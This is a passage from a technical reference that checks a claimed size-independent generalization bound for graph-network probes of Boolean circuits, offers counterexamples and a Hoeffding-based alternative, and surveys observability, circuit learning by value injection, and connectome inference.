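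- population risk: R(h) = Σᵥ w(v) · J(h(v), Q(v))^α
- empirical risk: R_N(h) = the average of J(h(v), Q(v))^α over the N draws

Suppose a probe's losses at a, b and r in the three-gate circuit are 4, 0.25 and 0.01, and α is ½. The snowflaked losses are then 2, 0.5 and 0.1. If all three gates are equally likely and the sample consists of b and r, the empirical risk is 0.3 and the population risk is about 0.87. The generalization gap is their difference, about 0.57.

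Training makes this gap harder to control, because it picks a probe that does well on the particular gates in the sample. The theorem therefore bounds the largest gap over all the probes that training could have picked. This is what "worst case" means here. The class contains every graph convolutional network with a given number of layers L and a given limit βₗ on the size of the weights in each layer. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draws,

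- largest gap ≤ c · [C_J(C_H + C_Q) · D^(3/2)]^α · (1 + √ln(2/δ))/√N

where c is an unspecified constant that doesn't depend on the circuit. The other constants do depend on the problem. The last column gives their values for the three-gate circuit with four candidates, η = 0.9, and a two-layer probe with p = 1 and weight limits of 10 and 1.

| Constant | What it measures | Value or limit | Example |
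|---|---|---|---|
| C_J | How fast the loss changes as a prediction or reading changes | 1 for the Aitchison distance | 1 |
| C_Q | How fast the readings change across the graph | K, the largest distance between two readings | 4.66 |
| C_H | How fast a probe's output changes across the graph | 2√(m − 1) · ((3 + ν)/2)^(p(L−1)) · β₁⋯β_L | 86.6 |
| D | The largest distance between two gates | Of the order of ν^h or K, whichever is larger | 4.66 |

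D uses a combined distance, the larger of the hitting-probability distance between two gates and the Aitchison distance between their readings. In the example, the readings are further apart than the gates, so all three pairs are 4.66 apart. On larger trees the hitting-probability distance is the larger one, because traffic halves at each tape cell and so the distance grows in proportion to the number of cells. In a binary tree the two gates furthest apart are the last two in the bottom row, which are about 711 apart at height 10 and about 727,000 at height 20.

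The factor 1/√N is the usual rate at which the average of independent draws approaches its expected value, so halving the gap takes four times as many draws. Kratsios and colleagues call this rate optimal, but the constants that multiply 1/√N can be large. For a circuit with three gates, with c equal to 1 and α equal to ½, the values in the table imply that a gap of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires about 780,000 draws.

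### Evaluating the bound on larger trees

The effect of tree size is easier to see with every other constant set to 1. Suppose first that K grows as fast as ν^h, as the paper allows. The bracket then contains ν^h to the power 5/2, of which C_Q supplies one power and D the rest. For a binary tree, 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, the bound is

- 2^(5αh/2) · (1 + √ln 40)/√10,000 = 2^(5αh/2) · 0.0292

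With α = 1/h, the height cancels and the bound is about 0.165 at both height 10 and height 20. With α = ½, the bound at height 10 is about 169, and reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁰ draws, or about 28 million for each of the 1,023 gates. If K is constant, as it is for a fixed η and m, the exponent is 3/2 instead of 5/2. The bound for α = 1/h is then about 0.083, and reducing the bound for α = ½ at height 10 to 0.1 would take about 28 million draws in total.

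Even the better figure is of little use at height 10. If every gate is equally likely to be drawn, a coverage formula in the same paper implies that 10,000 draws reach all 1,023 gates with at least 94% probability. A researcher who has a reading at every gate doesn't need a probe, because the answers can be looked up. At height 20 there are 1,048,575 gates, and 10,000 draws reach fewer than 1% of them. A guarantee that didn't depend on the size of the tree would be valuable there.

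Setting α to 1/h keeps the bound constant, but it also changes what the bound measures. At height 20, α is 0.05:

| Loss J | J^½ | J^0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.66 | 2.16 | 1.08 |

A near-perfect prediction and a poor one now have similar losses. Suppose a probe has a loss of 0.01 at every sampled gate, so its empirical risk is 0.79. A gap of 0.165 allows a population risk of 0.96, the same as for a probe with a loss of 0.44 at every gate. As α approaches 0, every nonzero loss approaches 1, and the risk becomes the share of gates at which the probe isn't perfect.

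This bound is still informative if the probe reproduces every sampled reading exactly. The probe's empirical risk is then 0, its population risk is at most 0.165, and at most 21% of the gates can have a loss above 0.01. But a graph convolutional network usually fits its readings only approximately, which makes the bound much less informative.

Kratsios and colleagues defend the choice as a priori tuning of α. This answers the possible objection that a researcher could adjust α to make the results look better, since the researcher knows the height before drawing any gates. But the risks at different heights still aren't comparable, and the bound described as "independent of graph size" uses a loss function that changes with the size of the graph.

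### Earlier bounds

Most bounds of this kind have the form C/√N + √ln(1/δ)/√N. As Detering and colleagues explain, C depends on the richness of the class of models, measured by the number of models in it or by how many are needed to approximate the rest. A richer class contains more models that fit the sample by chance but fail elsewhere.

Transductive versions often measure richness by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the best model in the class can match random plus and minus signs. According to the *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*, Oono and Suzuki (2020) gave the first known bound of this kind for node classification. *Learning Theory Can (Sometimes) Explain Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2021) develops this approach by treating the graph as part of the model class, whereas earlier work typically used it as a penalty for giving connected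 nodes different answers. The connections affect C directly because they limit which labellings a network can produce.

Other bounds apply to one learning algorithm instead of a whole class. They rely on stability, which is measured by how far any prediction moves when we swap one labelled node for an unlabelled one and retrain. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) calls an algorithm uniformly stable if no prediction can move by more than β, and bounds the difference between training and test error in terms of β. *Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms* had already applied this idea to a method that smooths labels over a graph, with a bound that depends on the graph's diameter and an eigenvalue of its Laplacian.

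These results also differ in how they model the sample. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning and its Applications* (2023) distinguishes random splitting, which divides a fixed set into labelled and unlabelled parts, from random sampling, which it describes as closer to practice. For both, it proves bounds that depend on how far training shifts a probability distribution over models.

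Detering and colleagues took a geometric route, which Kratsios and colleagues extend. LSE's *Learning from a single network*, written by one of the 2025 paper's authors, describes the difficulty that motivated it: someone who has one social network or one citation network can't sample another. The 2025 theorem covers undirected graphs and every model whose output changes by at most B per step along the graph. It fixes α at ½. Apart from a factor for the smoothness of the loss and the models, its main term is the smaller of two quantities, where k is the number of nodes and s is the graph's diameter plus the range of the labels:

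- 4√s · log₂N/√N
- 48ks/√N

The second has no logarithm but grows with the number of nodes, k. It is smaller than the first only when log₂N exceeds 12k√s, which would take more than 2¹²⁰ draws even for a graph of ten nodes. In practice, the 2025 theorem therefore relies on the first. The 2026 paper aims for a bound with neither the logarithm nor the factor of k.

### From risks to a line

The proof first shows that the loss of every probe in the class changes by at most C·d between two gates at distance d, where C = C_J(C_H + C_Q). The snowflaked loss therefore changes by at most (C·d)^α.

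The two risks average the same function with different weights. The population risk uses the researcher's probabilities, while the empirical risk uses the share of draws that landed on each gate. Think of each set of weights as piles of sand on the gates, and let the cost of moving a unit of sand over a distance d be d^α. The Wasserstein distance W_α is the least cost of turning one set of piles into the other. A standard theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, then gives

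- |R(h) − R_N(h)| ≤ C^α · W_α

In the three-gate example, each gate has a population weight of ⅓. A sample of b and r gives those two gates weight ½ each and gate a weight 0. Moving ⅙ from b and ⅙ from r to a restores the population weights. Every pair of gates is 4.66 apart, so with α = ½, the total weight moved times the distance to the power α is ⅓ · √4.66, or about 0.72.

W_α doesn't depend on the probe. The proof uses it to cover every probe in the class at once, because if W_α is small, none of them can have a large gap.

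The next step is to show that W_α shrinks quickly as N grows. How quickly it shrinks depends on the dimension of the space. For points on a line, the expected Wasserstein distance (with ordinary distance as the cost) is at most √2 times the length they span, divided by √N. In a plane, the rate has an extra logarithmic factor, and in m ≥ 3 dimensions it slows to N^(−1/m). With N = 10,000 draws, the factor that depends on N is 0.01 on a line, about 0.05 in three dimensions and about 0.22 in six.

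Kratsios and colleagues therefore want to put the gates on a line. Their Proposition A.1 covers any finite set of points whose distances all lie between 1 and D. It gives each point x a position f(x) on the line such that

- d(x, y)^α/(S·D^(α/2)) ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ S·d(x, y)^α

with S = 1.05^(3/2)(1 + θ) for some θ below 1, so S is less than 2.16. The upper limit stops points from drifting too far apart, and the lower limit stops them from bunching together. Converting the result on the line back to the original distances costs a further factor of S·D^(α/2). This gives Lemma A.1, according to which

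- W_α ≤ c · D^(3α/2) · (1 + √ln(2/δ))/√N

with probability at least 1 − δ. Multiplying by C^α gives Theorem 3.1.

### Six points that do not fit

The problem is in Proposition A.1. Kratsios and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 3 February 2026 and have since revised it. PulseAugur's *New probe method offers statistical guarantees for iterative computations* lists the revised abstract as version 3. That abstract still attributes the result to the one-dimensional embedding, and the revised proof still uses Lemma A.1. The counterexamples below come from this reference's own check, not from a published critique.

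Six points that are all exactly 1 apart satisfy the proposition's conditions with D = 1. The choice of α makes no difference, because every power of 1 is 1. On the line, neighbouring points must be more than 0.464 apart, because S is less than 1.05^(3/2) · 2. The five gaps between them therefore add up to more than 2.32. But the first and last points are also 1 apart in the original space, so they must be less than 2.16 apart on the line, and no arrangement satisfies both requirements.

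The mistake is in the last part of the embedding. The proof cites a theorem by Har-Peled and Mendel that limits the number of dimensions needed for a given distortion. The paper takes this limit to be θ^(−q), where q depends on how spread out the points are. This limit approaches 1 as θ does, so the proof picks a θ that makes it less than 2, rounds down, and concludes that one dimension is enough. Six equidistant points show that the formula, taken literally, fails when θ is that close to 1.

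Equidistant points show that Lemma A.1 is false, not just that its proof fails. If the population puts equal weight on 2N points, all 1 apart, then N draws reach at most half of them. The undrawn points hold at least half of the population weight and none of the sample weight, so at least ½ of the weight must move a distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance is therefore at least ½ for every possible sample. Lemma A.1 requires it to shrink in proportion to 1/√N, which is impossible for large enough N, whatever the value of c. With the constants in the proof, the expected distance for N = 10,000 would be at most 0.066.

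### The same obstacle on the tree

The circuit has this problem with α = 1/h even though gates in a tree aren't equidistant, because raising the distances to such a small power makes them nearly equal. At height 10, the closest two gates in a binary tree are about 2.6 apart and the furthest two are about 711 apart. Raised to the power 0.1, these distances become 1.10 and 1.93.

For the proposition to hold, 1,023 gates would have to lie on the line with neighbours more than 0.36 apart. They would span more than 370, but the upper limit allows less than 4.2.

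Lemma A.1 fails in the same way. At height 20, with all gates equally likely, 10,000 draws leave more than 99% of the gates without a reading. Nearly all the weight has to move, and each unit moved adds at least 1.05 to W_α, so W_α is at least 1.04. The constants in the proof imply that its expected value is at most 0.18.

The choice of α meant to remove the effect of tree size also makes the tree behave like a set of equidistant points. A larger α would preserve more of the differences between distances, but the factor D^(3α/2) would then grow with the tree.

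A correct version of the lemma has to include the number of gates k. The weight that needs to move is on average at most ½√(k/N), and no unit moves further than D, so the expected cost is at most

- ½ · D^α · √(k/N)

For the tree of height 20, getting this below 0.1 takes about 100 million draws, or 96 per gate.

The 2025 paper has a similar problem, though Detering and colleagues were more cautious in one respect. They use the same theorem by Har-Peled and Mendel but round the number of dimensions up to two, which produces their logarithm. When they use a line, they accept a distortion of up to 12k times the square root of the diameter, which leads to the bound with a factor of k. That embedding is sound, but two dimensions are too few for a large set of equidistant points. Such points occur in ordinary graphs, since any two nodes are one step apart if every node connects to every other.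 With 20,000 of them and 10,000 draws, the 2025 paper's estimate of the expected Wasserstein distance is 0.27, while the true value is at least 0.5.

In this case the theorem itself fails. Suppose a network has two million nodes, all connected to one another, whose true labels are all 0, and the sample consists of a million draws. One permitted model predicts 0 at every sampled node and 1 everywhere else. With absolute error as the loss, its empirical risk is 0 and its population risk is at least ½, so the gap exceeds the theorem's limit of about 0.24 at 95% confidence.

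That counterexample doesn't apply to Theorem 3.1 of the 2026 paper, because the theorem covers a much narrower class of probes. Lemma A.1 has to hold for every function that varies slowly enough over the graph, including one that is 0 at the sampled gates and 1 at the rest. A graph convolutional network applies the same weights at every gate, so its outputs at two gates can't differ just because one was sampled. They can differ only if the gates have different mixtures of output bits around them. The theorem may well be true for these networks, but this proof doesn't establish it.

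### A guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality

If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, an elementary result from 1963 is enough. One suitable loss is 1 when the probe's most likely gate is wrong and 0 when it is right, so that the population risk is simply the share of gates the probe gets wrong, weighted by their chances of being drawn. For a single probe chosen before the draws, the losses at the drawn gates are independent and their expected value is the population risk. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

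- |R(h) − R_N(h)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, that is 0.014. The number of gates doesn't appear in the formula, for the same reason that the margin of error in an opinion poll hardly depends on the size of the country.

A researcher who trains the probe needs the inequality to hold for every probe that training might select. If there are M of them, allowing each a failure probability of δ/M makes the total at most δ, and the formula becomes

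- largest gap ≤ √(ln(2M/δ)/(2N))

For a million probes this is 0.030. The cost of a larger class is modest because M appears inside a logarithm, but the number of possible probes can be enormous:

| Class of probes | Number of probes | Bound at N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One probe, chosen in advance | 1 | 0.014 |
| A million probes | 10⁶ | 0.030 |
| Graph network with 4 weights, 8 bits each | 2³² | 0.036 |
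| Graph network with 1,000 weights, 16 bits each | 2^16,000 | 0.74 |
| Any assignment of four gate types, height 10 | 4^1,023 | 0.27 |
| Any assignment of four gate types, height 20 | 4^1,048,575 | 8.5 |

A bound above 1 is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. A better formula wouldn't help much in the last row, where the class contains every assignment. Whatever the sample, one of those assignments is right at all the sampled gates and wrong at all the others, and at height 20 its gap would be at least 0.99.

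The number of gates matters in the last two rows only because a larger tree allows more assignments. A graph convolutional network has the same number of weights however many gates the tree has, and computers store each weight with a fixed number of bits, so the number of possible probes doesn't change either. This gives the independence from graph size that Kratsios and colleagues wanted, with an ordinary loss instead of one that changes with the height, and without using the distances between gates. It doesn't guarantee that any probe in the class has a low error.

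The number of draws needed depends on the probe's size. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes about 1,300 draws for the network with 4 weights and about 555,000 for the one with 1,000 weights. More careful arguments can lower the second figure, because many settings of the weights produce almost the same predictions, and counting them separately overstates how rich the class is.

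## When observed nodes determine the unobserved ones

Even a correct bound on the generalization gap doesn't show that a probe's predictions are right, because a probe can be equally wrong at the sampled gates and everywhere else. For example, a probe could assign a probability of 25% to each of four candidates at every gate. When η is 0.9, this prediction is an Aitchison distance of 2.85 from the true reading, whichever gate the node has. The average loss is therefore 2.85 both on any sample and over the whole circuit, so the gap is zero even though the predictions contain no information about the circuit.

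A gap bound is evidence of accuracy only when the error on the sample is also low. For the graph network with four weights and 10,000 draws, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to 3.6 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the trained network predicts the wrong gate in 2% of the draws, its error over the circuit is at most 5.6%. If it is wrong in 60% of the draws, the same bound implies an error of at least 56%. Whether any probe can reach a low error depends on how much information the observed nodes carry about the others.

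### Gates assigned at random

Suppose the circuit's builder picked each gate independently, with equal probability, from AND, OR, XOR and NAND. Learning the labels of a million other gates gives a researcher no reason to prefer one candidate at an unseen gate, so the expected accuracy there is 25%. Better training or a different graph network can't raise it. But in a circuit with a pattern, such as the equality checker with its row of XNOR gates, labels in one place are evidence about labels elsewhere.

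The probe that Kratsios and colleagues study also receives each gate's output bit, which helps a little. When the tape holds random bits, a gate in the lowest row has 16 equally likely combinations of gate type and input pair. Nine of them produce a 1, of which three come from OR, three from NAND, two from XOR and one from AND. After a 1, the best guess is therefore either OR or NAND, each of which is right in three cases out of nine. After a 0, the best guess is AND, which is right in three cases out of seven. Overall, the best guess is right in six cases out of 16, or 37.5%.

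For gates higher up, the probe also has the input bits, because they are the outputs of the gates below. Any input pair splits the four candidates into two groups, those that output 1 and those that output 0. The observer can tell which group contains the true gate but has to guess within it. With equally likely candidates, the best expected accuracy is the number of groups divided by the number of candidates:

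| What the observer has for one gate | Groups it can tell apart | Best expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of other gates only | 1 | 25% |
| Inputs and output for one input pair | 2 | 50% |
| Outputs for inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 3 | 75% |
| Outputs for all four input pairs | 4 | 100% |

In a binary tree of height 10, 512 of the 1,023 gates are in the lowest row. So with random gates and a random tape, no probe that works from a single round can average more than about 44% at the unsampled gates. This limit doesn't rule out a gap close to zero.

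### Error on the unseen gates

The population risk R also mixes gates the researcher has already read with gates that remain unknown. Let s be the chance that a new draw lands on a gate already in the sample. Then

- R = s · R_seen + (1 − s) · R_unseen

where R_seen and R_unseen are the average losses on the two groups, weighted by the chances of drawing each gate. If s is 0.9 and R is 0.05, the error on the unseen gates can be as high as 0.5, which happens when the probe makes no mistakes on the others.

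Statisticians call 1 − s the missing mass. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) defines it as the total probability of the classes that do not appear in a sample, and proves a new upper limit on it that holds with high probability. Statisticians usually have to estimate or bound the missing mass because they don't know the probabilities. A researcher who samples a circuit chooses the probabilities, and so can calculate it by adding up those of the gates not yet drawn.

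When all k gates are equally likely, N draws miss a given gate with probability (1 − 1/k)^N, or roughly e^(−N/k). The last column below assumes a population error of 0.05.

| Height | Gates | Draws | Gates unseen, on average | s | Highest possible error on unseen gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 2,355 | 102 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,000 | 0.06 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,000 | about 1,038,600 | 0.0095 | 0.0505 |

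A population error of 0.05 at height 10 means about 51 wrong gates. After 2,355 draws, all 51 could be among the 102 gates that the researcher has never read. After 10,000 draws, the researcher has usually read every gate. If one remains unseen, a low population error doesn't show whether the probe is right about it. At height 20, the draws reach so few gates that the population risk and the unseen risk are almost equal. A bound on the population risk is therefore most informative about unseen gates when the sample covers very little of the circuit.

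A researcher can also measure the unseen error directly by keeping some readings out of training. At height 20, more than 99% of these draws are of gates that the probe didn't train on. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 such draws are enough to estimate the unseen error to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. At height 10, there are 102 unseen gates, so reading all of them would be simpler.

### Identifying a gate from several rounds

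A gate's inputs and outputs can identify it without any reading at all. In the three-gate example, the circuit repeats the same three rounds, and an observer who has every bit obtains the following evidence:

| Round | Gate a | Gate b | Root r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) gives 1 | (1, 1) gives 1 | (1, 1) gives 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) gives 0 | (0, 1) gives 0 | (0, 0) gives 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) gives 1 | (1, 0) gives 0 | (1, 0) gives 1 |
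| Candidates left | XOR, NAND | AND | OR |

Two rounds are enough to identify gate b. Of the four candidates, only AND and OR output 1 for two 1s, and of those two, only AND outputs 0 for the inputs in round 2. The root takes three rounds, because both candidates left after round 1 also fit round 2. The rounds can't distinguish XOR from NAND at gate a, because it never receives two 0s, the only input pair on which they differ.

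Knowing b and r doesn't help identify a, because they determine what happens to a's output, which the observer already has. More rounds don't help either. For a to receive two 0s in a later round, r must output 0 while cell 0 holds a 0. But r is an OR, so it outputs 0 only if a does, and when cell 0 holds a 0, a outputs 0 only if cell 1 also holds a 0. Gate a therefore receives two 0s only if the tape starts with two 0s, as four of the 16 possible tapes do. From any of the other 12, the circuit with a NAND at a would produce the same bits at every node in every round. An experimenter who can set both of a's inputs to 0 needs only one round to tell which gate it is, because XOR outputs 0 and NAND outputs 1.

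The gates can be identified here partly because the list of candidates is short. If the list contained all 16 two-input gates, each input pair that a gate never receives would double the number of candidates left for it. Each of the three gates never receives one pair, so each would have two candidates left. For example, r might be an OR gate or a gate that copies a's output.

The probe can't use this method, because it has neither the base bits nor the evidence from other rounds. The theorem of Kratsios and colleagues also covers unfavourable circuits like this one, where even an observer with every bit from every round couldn't identify one of the gates.

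### Choosing which nodes to observe

Control theorists have studied a closely related question since the 1960s. They call a system observable if its outputs over time determine its initial state. They usually assume that they know the system's rules and are missing only its state, unlike in the circuit problem, where the gates have to be worked out from known outputs.

In *Observability of complex systems* (2013), Liu, Slotine and Barabási ask which variables of a large system an observer has to measure. They draw an arrow from variable x to variable y whenever y appears in the equation for x, since watching x can reveal something about y. They divide the graph into strongly connected components and call a component a root component if no arrow enters it from outside. Its variables affect nothing outside it, so an observer who measures none of them can't learn about them. Liu and colleagues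 prove that the observer must measure at least one variable in every root component.

They found that this was also sufficient in the biochemical networks they tested. In a simplified model of how cells break down glucose, with ten chemicals, measuring the end product pyruvate was enough to reconstruct the other nine. They also generated 1,000 random reaction systems with up to 221 compounds, and every connected system was observable from the sensors their rule picked. For the full metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, the rule gives 96 sensors for 1,668 chemicals, and for human metabolism, 293 for 2,763. These two networks were too large to test whether the sensors are sufficient, so the figures are lower bounds on the number needed.

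The rule is attractive because it needs only the wiring, but the wiring can fail to reveal symmetries in the dynamics. In a four-variable example from Liu and colleagues, doubling x₂ and halving x₄ doesn't change the course of x₁, so a sensor on x₁ can't distinguish the two states, even though it is sufficient under the rule. They expected such symmetries to be rare in nonlinear systems, but *Particle filtering of dynamical networks* (2018) reports that the method underestimates the number of sensors required. *Structural, Dynamical and Symbolic Observability* (2018) describes an improved version that removes nonlinear interactions before finding the root components. Even this version gives conditions that are necessary but not sufficient.

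Their theory concerns quantities that change continuously, and the three-gate circuit shows that its rule for placing sensors can fail for bits. The circuit's state is the content of the four tape cells. These cells form a single strongly connected component, so according to the rule, one sensor at any cell should be enough. A sensor at cell 3 is enough, because each bit moves one cell along per round and the sensor records the starting tape in reverse order over the first four rounds. Sensors at cells 0, 1 and 2 all fail. If the tape starts as 0, 0, 0, 0 or as 0, 0, 0, 1, those cells and the outputs of all three gates are 0 in every round, so even an observer who sees every gate's output can't tell the two starting tapes apart.

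Keeping the wiring but making a, b and r all XORs changes the answer. The outputs of r in rounds 2 to 5 are then the starting bits of cells 3, 2, 1 and 0, so watching the root alone reveals the whole starting tape. *Observability and reconstructibility of large-scale Boolean control networks via network aggregations* (2017) gives another example, with two networks that share a wiring graph but only one of which is observable. Therefore, no test based on wiring alone can decide observability for Boolean networks.

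### How hard the question is for Boolean networks

In a Boolean network, every node holds a bit and updates it at each step by applying a logical function to other nodes. Laschov, Margaliot and Even (2013), in *Observability of Boolean networks*, studied these networks with graph theory and proved that deciding whether one is observable is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can decide this for every network in time polynomial in the number of nodes. An exact test can compare all pairs of states, but for a tree of height 10, which reads 1,024 cells, the number of pairs has more than 600 digits.

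The problem is hard in general, but some cases are easy. In the looped tree, watching the last cell the tree reads reveals the starting tape, whatever the gates are. For networks made only of AND functions, *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Solving the Minimal Observability Problem* (2017) finds a smallest set of nodes to observe in polynomial time. Weiss and Margaliot (2018), in *Output Selection and Observer Design for Boolean Control Networks*, give a method for general networks whose running time grows linearly with the length of the network's description. It always selects enough nodes but may select more than necessary, because it relies on a condition that observable networks don't have to meet.

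Sun, Ching and Akutsu (2024), in *On the Number of Observation Nodes in Boolean Networks*, found that some networks of XOR functions are observable from one node, while any network of n nodes with two-input AND and OR functions needs at least 0.188n observed nodes. The second result follows from information theory. A random starting state contains n bits of information. An AND function of two random bits outputs 1 only a quarter of the time, so its output carries about 0.811 bits, as does the output of an OR function. After one step, the whole network therefore holds at most about 0.811n bits about its starting state. Later measurements depend only on the network's state after that step, so the other 0.189n bits must come from the first measurement, which gives at most one bit per observed node.

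In *On the Number of Observation Nodes in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sun, Ching and Akutsu (2026) extend their group's earlier work to recurrent neural networks with known weights. They first consider networks whose units are on or off, depending on whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold. For any size above three, they construct such a network that is observable from a single unit. In their four-unit example, five successive values of one unit are enough to distinguish all 16 possible starting states. But other threshold networks require a sensor on every unit.

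For ReLU networks whose states can be any real numbers, they prove that at least half the units need a sensor, no matter how densely the units are connected. Starting far from the origin in some direction makes certain units active, meaning that their output isn't zero, and starting far out in the opposite direction generally makes the other units active instead. In at least one of the two cases, no more than half of the n units are active, so no more than n/2 independent numbers remain after the first step. The initial measurements have to supply the rest.

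Leaky ReLU units avoid this loss by shrinking negative sums instead of replacing them with zero, so an observer can always calculate a unit's weighted sum from its output. Sun, Ching and colleagues (2026) use this in *On the Observability and Controllability of Leaky-ReLU Networks* to recover unmeasured units by subtraction. If a unit has two inputs, an observer who knows its output and one input can calculate the other. In one of their examples, four sensors are enough for a tree of seven units. For a strongly connected network of n units with at most K inputs each, 1 + (K − 1)(n − 1)/K sensors, rounded down, are always enough. That is about half the units when K is 2 and about 90% when K is 10, though some networks need only one sensor.

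Subtraction of this kind always works for XOR gates but not always for AND gates. If an XOR outputs 1 and one input is 0, the other input must be 1, but if an AND outputs 0 and one input is 0, the other input could be 0 or 1. This difference is also why observing the root reveals the whole starting tape in the all-XOR tree but not in the original circuit.

### Treating unknown gates as part of the state

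Liu and colleagues suggest extending the same theory to unknown rules by treating each unknown parameter as an extra state variable that never changes. Identifying the parameters then becomes an observability problem. With four candidate gates for each node, two constant bits can record which gate the node has, so the three-gate circuit has a ten-bit state, with four bits for the tape and six for the gates.

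In this larger system, the tape 1, 0, 1, 1 with an XOR at a and the same tape with a NAND at a are different states that produce identical outputs. *On Observability Decomposition of Boolean Control Networks* (2026) groups such indistinguishable states into classes and examines when one can split a Boolean network into an observable part and a remainder. For the tape 1, 0, 1, 1, an observer who has every bit can narrow the gates down to a class of two. Either a reading at a or a run from a tape that starts with two 0s would tell them apart.

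Work on continuous networks has gone further in identifying unknown functions, usually by assuming that an experimenter can drive the network. *Identification of Nonlinear Acyclic Networks in Continuous Time from Nonzero Initial Conditions* (2026) assumes that the graph is known and has no loops and that the experimenter can excite every node. It examines which nodes must be measured to identify the function on every connection. *Local Identifiability of Networks with Nonlinear Node Dynamics* (2024) requires much less access but assumes that every node applies the same known function, e^x − 1. If the network has no loops and only one source and one sink, exciting the source and measuring the sink is enough to identify the weights locally. This means that no other weights close to the true ones produce the same output, though distant ones might.

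### Learning a circuit by setting its wires

Setting both of a's inputs to 0 is a small example of a method that Angluin, Aspnes, Chen and Wu introduced in *Learning a circuit by injecting values* (2006). In their model, the experimenter can fix the values of any wires in a circuit but observes only its final output. The experimenter doesn't know the gates or the connections, and tries to find a circuit that gives the same output as the true one in every possible experiment.

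They prove that this takes polynomial time for circuits in which every gate has a limited number of inputs and the depth grows logarithmically with the circuit's size. The perfect tree belongs to this class, since its height is the logarithm of the number of base nodes. It also has no loops within one round, as their model requires.

For the tree, with the wiring known, the method is simple enough to carry out by hand. In the three-gate example, the experimenter starts at the top:

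- Force a and b to (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The root outputs 0, 1 and 1, which only OR does.
- Hold b at 0, so that r passes a's output on unchanged, and set a's inputs to the same three pairs. The root outputs 0, 1 and 0, so a is an XOR.
- Hold a at 0 and do the same for b. The root outputs 0, 0 and 1, so b is an AND.

These nine experiments identify all three gates from the root's output alone. In a larger tree, the experimenter works down from the root and holds one side input fixed at every gate on the path to the root. Three experiments per gate are still enough, so 3,069 experiments suffice for a tree of height 10.

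The experimenter has to hold the side inputs at values that let changes in a node reach the root. If b were held at 1, r would output 1 whatever a did, and the experimenter would learn nothing about a. AND, OR, XOR and NAND gates always have a side value that lets changes through. If r instead ignored its first input and copied b, no experiment that observes only the root could identify a. A learner could then put any gate in a's place and still match every output.

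The method has limits in other circuits, especially when one wire feeds several gates. Angluin and her co-authors proved that learning AND/OR circuits of unrestricted depth is NP-hard even with two inputs per gate, and that it requires exponentially many experiments if the number of inputs is also unrestricted. *Learning large-alphabet and analog circuits with value injection queries* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2008) removes the limit on depth for circuits with a bounded number of inputs per gate and no shortcuts. A shortcut is a wire between two gates that a longer path also connects, and trees never have one. The paper also extends the method to analog circuits, with an approximate result, as long as small changes in a gate's inputs cause only small changes in its output. *Learning Acyclic Probabilistic Circuits Using Test Paths* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2009) covers circuits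 whose gates behave randomly.

The 2008 paper also compares kinds of access. Earlier work on gene networks had shown that experimenters who can switch genes on and off, and who see the state of every node at every step, can learn the structure efficiently if each gene depends on only a few others. Learning a circuit from only its ordinary inputs and outputs is intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions, even at logarithmic depth. A learner who controls internal wires but sees only the output falls between these two cases. The probe of Kratsios and colleagues records every gate's output, but only for one round and without any control over the inputs.

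*SAT-based Reverse Engineering of Gate-Level Schematics using Fault Injection and Probing* (2018) considers an attacker who wants to copy a chip's design and can use a laser either to measure a node's value or to change it. Input-output data and measurements can be consistent with more than one circuit, so a solver picks the nodes where the attacker should inject a fault. Faults that change the chip's output are perhaps the most informative, because they show that no other gate masked the change.

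## Predicting unrecorded neurons when the wiring is known

Neuroscientists face a version of this problem in which they know the graph but lack most of the activity. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain or circuit and the synapses that join them. Electron microscopy has produced connectomes for several small animals. The fruit fly larva's brain has 3,013 neurons and 111,243 connections (Therianos, 2026, *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*). Recording the activity of all these neurons is much harder than mapping them, so an experimenter usually records a few and wants to infer the activity of the rest.

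*The Virtual Patch Clamp* (2019), an early attempt, combined existing models into a simulator of the roundworm *C. elegans*, including its body and connectome. The simulated worm's state at each time step is a list of 994 numbers. The aim was to infer that state, including the voltages of unobserved neurons, from the kind of calcium signals that microscopes can capture.

Such a simulator needs more than the connectome. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, point out that synapse counts don't translate directly into connection strengths. A wiring diagram also omits how excitable each neuron is, which neurons are electrically coupled, and which chemicals are altering the circuit's behaviour at the time.

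### One wiring diagram, several kinds of activity

A network of three neurons, A, B and C, shows how much these omissions matter. Each neuron has a voltage, which is the sum of its inputs, and an output, which is its voltage times a gain that measures how strongly the neuron responds. A and B excite all three neurons, including themselves, and C inhibits all three. The connections onto B and C are, respectively, two and three times as strong as those onto A.

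Let s be A's output plus B's output minus C's output. One step later, the voltages of A, B and C are s, 2s and 3s. Multiplying these by the gains gives the new outputs, so

- next s = (g_A + 2g_B − 3g_C) · s

An experimenter with the full connectome knows the 1, 2 and −3 in this formula, but not the gains. The table shows A's voltage at its starting value of 8 and over the next two steps.

| Gains of A, B, C | Factor per step | Voltage of A |
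|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 8, 12, 18 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | −1 | 8, −8, 8 |

The same wiring can produce activity that dies away, grows or oscillates.
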